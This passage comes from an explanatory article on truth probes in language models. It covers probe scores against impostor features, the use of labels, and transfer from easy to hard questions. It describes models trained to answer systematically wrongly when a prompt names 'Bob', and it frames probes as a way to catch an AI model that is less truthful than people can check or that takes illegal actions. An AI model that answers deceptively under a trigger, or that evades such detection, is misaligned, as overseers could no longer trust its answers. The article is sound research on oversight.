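| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Pairs of true and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
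| The new probe's data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probe based on "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328 when both answers followed the character's prompt. The same probe scored 0.991 when the researchers placed both answers after the assistant's prompt, so inserting an answer that the model would not have written does not explain the drop.

On the compliance test, all but one of the earlier probes ranked wrong answers in the required format above right answers in the wrong format. The exception scored 0.956 on that test but 0.000 on the test with Nora, so it was not a reliable truth probe either. Likelihood alone cannot explain the low scores, because the chat version of the city and translation probe scored 1.000 when truth and likelihood conflicted.

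The fitting data may explain part of the problem. In the chat version, the user asks the model to state a fact, so every true statement complies with the request and every false one violates it, which is another case of perfect aliasing. But the plain-text version, which contains no such request, scored even lower. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that honesty training may also contribute, by leading the model to represent dishonesty as a kind of disobedience.

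### A probe fitted to data in which the features disagree

The new probe is an ordinary logistic regression trained on affirmative statements, negated statements and forced-opposite questions. In one such question, the system prompt tells the model always to answer "no", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers insert both "yes" and "no" as answers and label "yes" as true. The models assigned more than 99 per cent of the probability to the wrong answer they were told to give, so in these examples the true answer is neither the compliant nor the likely one.

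The researchers also changed where they read the activation, from the last token of the statement to a marker that ends the model's turn. They measured the effect of each change separately.

| Probe | Characters, same prompt | Against compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, read at the last token | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Plain text, read at the end-of-turn marker | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Chat format, read at the end-of-turn marker | 0.885 | 0.105 |
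| With forced-opposite questions added | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Most of the improvement on the characters came from reading a different token, but this change barely affected the compliance score. The forced-opposite questions then fixed the compliance problem and further improved performance on the characters. Dependence on compliance therefore seems to explain only a small part of the plain-text probe's failure in role-play. The probe fitted to pairs of true and false answers supports this, since it scored 0.901 on the characters despite scoring 0.032 against compliance.

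### Does the new probe exclude impostors nobody listed?

Von Klinski and colleagues designed the fitting data to separate truth from likelihood and compliance, so, as they say, the perfect scores against those two features are not surprising. The result against a character's belief is more informative. The fitting data contain no characters with false beliefs, yet adding the forced-opposite questions raised the score on that test from 0.791 to 1.000 in Llama and from 0.000 to 0.999 in Gemma 3 27B. Fitting data that separate truth from some impostors can evidently help to exclude another that they do not address.

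This does not always work, and a probe that passes all three tests can still fail elsewhere. In Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored at least 0.99 on each of the three tests but only 0.171 on the characters with a shared prompt. Some other feature must have caused the failure, or the three tested features caused it in a way that the tests did not capture. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably many more such features, and that their own probe might fail because of them.

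In all three models, their probe performed worst on a fictional character. With the shared prompt, its AUROC for the Harry Potter wizard was 0.892 in Llama and 0.693 in Gemma 3. The researchers suggest that the models learned about these fictional worlds from long, internally consistent descriptions, so facts about those worlds are entangled with facts about the real world. If so, a coherent set of false beliefs can still affect the probe's score.

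In the character dataset, writing style is also tied to truth, because the ordinary assistant wrote all the true answers and the characters wrote all the false ones, even when both follow the same prompt. A probe could do well by detecting the assistant's style, and this could account for some of the 0.976 on the characters. To check, the researchers could have the assistant state falsehoods and the characters state truths, each in their usual style. Style cannot explain the results on the smaller datasets, where the two answers to a question differ only in a word, a number or the brackets.

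Longer conversations may bring in other features. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe to the first turn of conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and tracked its output after the user spoke again. The output moved with the answer the model kept. The model may have changed its belief, or the probe may have detected which answer the model was standing by. These possibilities are hard to tell apart in a single exchange, and von Klinski and colleagues tested only single exchanges.

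A probe for what a well-informed person would say could also have gotten every one of the new probe's scores. A human reviewer approved the correct answer to every question in the character dataset. The smaller datasets contain questions such as whether 11 is prime, and the fitting data covers cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols.

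## The labels the test still needs

Researchers call CCS an unsupervised method because its loss contains no true/false labels. But anyone who uses it to find a truth direction still needs labels to build balanced data, to decide which end of the direction means "true" (a few are enough for this), to choose among candidate directions and to measure transfer. Labels can't distinguish truth from another property that matches it on every statement people can label, however many labels there are.

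### Where labels enter

Canavan and colleagues fitted CCS and PCA probes on solutions to school maths problems without giving either method the correct answers, but they used those answers to make four related decisions.

| Decision | How they made it |
|---|---|
| Which examples to use | Kept one correct and one incorrect solution for each problem |
| Which layer to read | Took the layer where CCS did best on the unmodified problems |
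| Which end of the direction is "true" | Took the sign with the higher AUROC |
| How well the probe works | Compared its scores with the correct answers on held-out problems |

This is reasonable in an experiment, but Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would have the test labels for tasks beyond human ability. On such a task, a researcher would have to make all four decisions without them.

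Even the sign depends on which labels the researcher uses. In the experiment where Alice gave wrong answers about companies, Farquhar and colleagues set each probe's sign using only the texts on other topics, which were half of the total. If they had used labels from all the texts, a probe that followed Alice's answers would have scored about the same with either sign, so the choice would have been arbitrary. Similarly, a sign that is correct for easy statements is correct for hard ones only if the probe's relation to truth doesn't reverse between the two, which a transfer test is partly meant to check.

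The prompt is another hidden choice. The careful-professor prompt changed the probes' accuracy, but Farquhar and colleagues see no principled way to decide which prompt best brings out a model's knowledge. Researchers could choose the prompt that gives the most accurate probes, but they would need labels to measure accuracy.

Balancing the data is difficult because a researcher who collects unlabelled claims doesn't know how many are true. Canavan and colleagues suggest estimating the labels with a weak classifier, such as the model's own answers, and resampling the data to even them out. They warn that this could run into the other problems they studied. For example, if the weak classifier followed a character's opinion, the researcher would balance the data by that opinion instead of by truth.

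Choosing a probe and scoring it also require separate sets of labels. Suppose a researcher has ten labelled statements and 1,024 probes that guess at random. Each probe has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so on average one of them will. If the researcher picks that probe, its perfect score on those ten statements is no evidence that it detects truth.

Burns and the commenter who argued from simplicity discussed whether to use labels to fit a probe or to check it. The commenter would use any labels for fitting, but would suspect overfitting if a method needed them to perform well. Burns doubted that checking the consistency of a probe fitted with labels would reveal much. He seems right, since any yes/no property has a perfectly consistent probe. When labels are scarce, some should therefore go to the final check.

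### Burns's short list

Burns proposed a way to identify a model's beliefs with very little outside information. He expected future language models to represent only a few truth-like features, such as "what a person would say" and "what the model itself believes". A researcher could find them one at a time by running a method like CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and then pick the model's beliefs from the list. Burns thought this choice would take one to three bits of information, enough to choose among two to eight features. He would not have been very concerned if it took ten bits, enough to choose among 1,024.

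Burns hoped to find those bits without labels. On questions that only the model can answer, a feature for what a person would say should give no clear answer, while a feature for the model's beliefs should give a confident one. A reader objected that people are often confident when they are wrong. Burns replied that researchers can choose questions on which people have no opinion. They then only have to know that no person has an answer, which is much easier than knowing the answer. But the test selects for confidence, so a feature for the beliefs of an overconfident character would also pass.

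Farquhar and colleagues disagree that the list is short, because they expect models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups. Burns had anticipated part of this objection. He doubted that a model would work out what Bill Gates thinks about a random question unless the prompt mentioned Gates. They therefore disagree mainly about which beliefs a model represents when the prompt doesn't call for them.

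Even a long list of rivals is manageable if the researcher has some reliable labels. Suppose, for example, that the labels are perfect and that every rival disagrees with truth on at least 2 per cent of statements. The probability that a given rival matches all of n random labels is then at most 0.98ⁿ. With N rivals, the probability that at least one matches them all is at most N × 0.98ⁿ. The table shows how many labels bring this bound down to 1 per cent.

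| Rivals to truth | Random labels needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 228 |
| 7 | 325 |
| 1,023 | 571 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 3,659 |

Going from one rival to about a thousand multiplies the number of labels needed by only 2.5. The assumed 2 per cent rate of disagreement with truth matters more. If a rival disagrees with truth on only 0.02 per cent of statements, excluding it takes about a hundred times as many labels. The more serious form of the objection is that a model that represents many agents' beliefs is more likely to represent some that are this close to truth.

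### Deciding between two candidates with imperfect labels

Real labels contain mistakes. Suppose only two candidates remain, they disagree on 2 per cent of items, and each label has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong at random. Only one candidate is truth, and the researcher initially considers both equally likely.

Where the candidates agree, a label is equally likely whichever of them is truth, so it doesn't change the odds. Where they disagree, the label matches the true candidate with probability 0.9 and the impostor with probability 0.1. Each label on a disagreement therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the candidate it matches by 9. On a logarithmic scale, the average gain for truth is:

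0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9 = 0.8 × ln 9 ≈ 1.76 nats

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to ln 100, or about 4.61 nats. At 1.76 nats per disagreement, reaching those odds takes about 4.61 / 1.76 = 2.6 disagreements. Only one item in 50 is a disagreement, so the researcher needs about 130 random labels.

That figure is an average, because the odds move in jumps. A lead of two labels gives 81 to 1, and a lead of three gives 729 to 1. A researcher who wants at least 100 to 1 therefore needs a lead of three, which takes an average of 3 / 0.8 = 3.75 disagreements, or about 190 random labels.

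The same calculation shows why determining a direction's sign takes few labels. The two possible signs give opposite answers on every item, so if the probe is otherwise perfect, 2.6 labels are enough on average instead of 130. If the probe is right on only 70 per cent of items, the number rises to about 22.

A researcher can also avoid most of the 190 labels by labelling only items on which the two candidates disagree. Finding these items requires running both candidates on a large amount of text, but no labels. About four labels on them would be as informative as 190 labels on random items. However, the candidates may differ mainly on questions that people find hard, where a 10 per cent error rate would be optimistic.

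If the candidates agree on every item that people can label, each label multiplies the odds by 1, so the odds are still even after a million labels.

### Labels that repeat people's mistakes

The calculation changes if labelling errors are not random. Suppose the alternative to truth is "what most people believe", which differs from truth exactly where most people are wrong. The labellers may share these misconceptions. If they label a fraction r of the disagreements correctly, a researcher who still assumes a random error rate of 10 per cent will calculate an average of (2r − 1) × ln 9 nats of evidence for truth per disagreement.

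| Disagreements labelled correctly | Nats per disagreement | Typical odds for truth after 130 labels | After 260 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.76 | 100 to 1 | 10,000 to 1 |
| 70% | 0.88 | 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 10% | −1.76 | 1 to 100 | 1 to 10,000 |

In the last row, more labels make the researcher more confident in the impostor, even though the labels' overall error rate could be low. If the labellers make mistakes only on items where the candidates disagree, they are wrong on just 1.8 per cent of all items, compared with 10 per cent in the first row. The test depends on their error rate on the items where the candidates disagree.

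Random label errors and errors that copy common belief also affect the transfer score differently. With equal numbers of true and false statements, random errors in 10 per cent of the labels change an AUROC of A to 0.8A + 0.1. A perfect probe then scores 0.9 and a useless one scores 0.5, so the better probe still scores higher. If the labels copy common belief, a perfect truth probe scores about 0.98 in this example, while a probe that tracks common belief scores 1.

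Consistent labels don't protect against this. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes a task on which pretrained models are far better than people. On that task, labels from five annotators were perfectly consistent but only 60 per cent accurate on 100 test examples. Buying more labels of the same kind would not help either. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) measures the trade-off between many cheap labels and fewer good ones on yes/no tasks. Quantity can make up for low quality when errors cancel out, but errors from shared misconceptions don't cancel out.

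### From easy questions to hard ones

People make fewer mistakes on easy statements, so the obvious plan is to label those and rely on transfer for the rest. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports that language models trained on easy data often did nearly as well on hard questions as models trained on hard data. They closed 70 to 100 per cent of the gap between an unsupervised baseline and those models. Easy data can be the better choice when labels for hard data are noisy or expensive.

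The paper also finds that the recovery may begin to decline when the difference in difficulty is large enough. Poulis and colleagues saw something similar in probes, which often transferred poorly from short lists and simple arithmetic to harder versions. People had reliably labelled the hard questions in the 2024 paper, so its results cover questions that are hard by various measures but not beyond human ability. The models may also have memorised some of the answers during pretraining.

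An earlier experiment combined the step from easy to hard with a step from honest to dishonest answers. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. For example, when the prompt contains "Bob", one model accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so it judges 37 + 15 = 62 to be true. Another says a city is in the northern hemisphere if it is east of Greenwich. The researchers trained each of eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on 12 datasets. This produced 96 quirky models, all small by current standards.

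They ranked the questions by difficulty, using measures such as the size of the smaller number in a sum, and called the bottom quarter easy and the top quarter hard. In the main test, they fitted probes to Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. This imitates the position of an overseer who can check a model's answers only on easy questions and worries that the model is less truthful on hard ones.

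Mallen and colleagues reported the share of a performance gap that each probe recovered:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is an average AUROC of 0.53, from probes trained on Bob's answers to Bob's questions, and the ceiling is 0.87, from probes trained on the correct answers to Alice's questions. The best method reached 0.79, about three quarters of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

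| Method | Fitted to Alice's easy questions | Fitted to all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% | – |
| Difference of means | 69% | – |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 54% | 36% |

Surprisingly, CCS and PCA did much worse in the second column, even though the researchers used correct labels to set their signs. Neither method needs labels for fitting, so they can use Bob's hard questions directly, which should be their main advantage. One possible reason for the poor results is that the wider data contain more features that compete with truth, such as which name is in the prompt.

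Labels also made probes less sensitive to wording. When the researchers replaced the single question format with a mixture of at least ten, the share that CCS recovered in Mistral-7B fell from 67 per cent to about zero, while the share that logistic regression on contrast pairs recovered fell only from 87 to 83 per cent.

However, Alice's questions have the same weakness as Jayabahu's ally trials, because the correct answer is also the one the model will give. On Bob's questions, probes from the middle layers usually followed the correct answer, while those from later layers sometimes followed Bob's answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose margin above an AUROC of 0.5 was at least 95 per cent of the best layer's. If the best layer scores 0.90, for example, the rule picks the first layer to reach 0.88. Applying the rule requires labels only from the fitting data,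 but the researchers adopted it because of how different layers transferred in experiments like this one.

One advantage of CCS and PCA was that they rarely switched to Bob's answers, and their scores on the fitting data were a good guide to how well they would transfer. The labelled methods' scores were a much poorer guide. Mallen and colleagues suggest looking for a labelled method with the same tendency.

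The experiment also bears on the dispute about Burns's list. Probes fitted to Bob's answers on Bob's questions still followed Bob's answers on Alice's questions, which the model answers correctly. The activations therefore still contained a belief that the prompt did not call for. This gives Farquhar and colleagues some support, but the experiment involves only two characters, which the researchers trained into the model, and Bob's "beliefs" are simple properties such as a city's longitude.

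Mallen and colleagues point out a more basic limit. They assume that the model tracks truth on the questions people can check, but it might instead use another process that gives correct answers to them. Labels on easy questions could not reveal this, for the same reason that they cannot expose a human simulator.

### Combining easy labels with unsupervised probes

Burns's list and easy labels could complement each other. Unsupervised methods would find the features that matter in the hard data, and easy labels would exclude the wrong ones. Canavan and colleagues tested this idea on Llama 3.1 8B, using Marks and Tegmark's "larger than" statements as the easy data. They combined the two sources of information in two ways:

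- **Adding the losses.** A single probe minimises a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard data and an ordinary labelled loss on the easy data.
- **Weighting an ensemble.** The researchers take 128 or 256 directions, either random ones or principal components, and combine their scores. Directions with a higher AUROC on the easy data get more weight.

The second method resembles Burns's plan but blends the candidates instead of choosing one. A direction with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy data gets about 55 times the weight of one with 0.5. But if one direction out of 128 scores 0.9 and the others all score 0.5, the good one gets only 30 per cent of the total weight.

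Neither combination solved the problem of distracting features. A character's opinion still lowered accuracy on the maths problems, and only the ensembles of principal components resisted the influence of political stance on the political statements. Canavan and colleagues report this resistance for those ensembles in general, and one version is weighted without labels, so the easy labels may not be the cause.

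The third dataset consists of comments from news sites. The researchers turned each comment into a claim, such as "This comment is sexually explicit", and asked whether it was true. The methods did well on claims about toxicity. But when the claims were about sexual explicitness, the answers of nearly every method matched the toxicity labels about as well as the correct labels, or better. This included the ensembles that had resisted interference from political stance. The exception was a prompting method in which the model labels examples and then reuses its own labels in later prompts.

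Canavan and colleagues conclude that no method was reliable across the problems they studied, and that combinations and ensembles helped only partly. They did not test methods that retrain the model itself, or consistency rules stricter than those in CCS.

The choice of easy data may explain some of the failure, since probes fitted only to "larger than" statements did badly even on "smaller than" ones. But Canavan and colleagues also tried adding more of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, and early results on the maths problems were similar.

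A more general explanation is that easy labels do little to correct a probe's weights on features that don't vary in the easy data. Suppose an activation has one number for truth, which is 1 or −1, and another for political stance, which is 0 in number comparisons and 10 or −10 in political statements. A probe with the direction (1, 0.2) classifies number comparisons perfectly. On political statements, truth adds 1 or −1 to its score and stance adds 2 or −2. If truth and stance are uncorrelated, the probe has an AUROC of 1 for stance and only 0.75 for truth.

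Adding the losses doesn't prevent this. A single direction can combine a component that detects truth in number comparisons with one that detects stance in political statements, and so do well on both parts of the loss. Easy labels would be more useful if the easy data also varied in the features a probe is likely to detect instead of truth on the hard data, for example by including simple political facts that favour each side. Researchers would need to know what those features are.

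Canavan and colleagues noticed the failures only because they had labels for the hard data. In a real application, such as looking for illegal actions that an AI system takes and people would miss, a probe could detect the wrong feature without anyone finding out.

### Finding labels where people are wrong

The most useful labels are for statements where truth differs from something else a probe could plausibly track, such as common belief. Experts can supply these labels for common misconceptions. Mallen and colleagues describe a design called sandwiching, in which a method may use only non-experts' labels and researchers then score it against experts' labels. To apply this to truth probes, researchers would fit a probe to non-experts' labels and test it on questions where non-experts share a mistake. The test would rule out a probe for common belief, but it couldn't distinguish a probe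 for truth from one for the beliefs of the best available experts.

A participant in the discussion of CCS suggested applying the method to open scientific questions that researchers expect to settle soon, which would provide labels that no expert has yet. Researchers would record the probe's answers first and score them once the questions were settled. A good score would be strong evidence that the probe doesn't just track current expert opinion, at least on questions where experts turned out to be wrong or had no view. A bad score would be harder to interpret, because the model may not know the answers.

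A probe can also help find mistakes in the labels. Mallen and colleagues note that a probe no more accurate than people is still useful if its errors differ from theirs. Experts could recheck the statements where the probe disagrees with the original labels. They would also need to recheck some where the two agree, because a probe that had learned the labellers' misconceptions would agree with their wrong labels.
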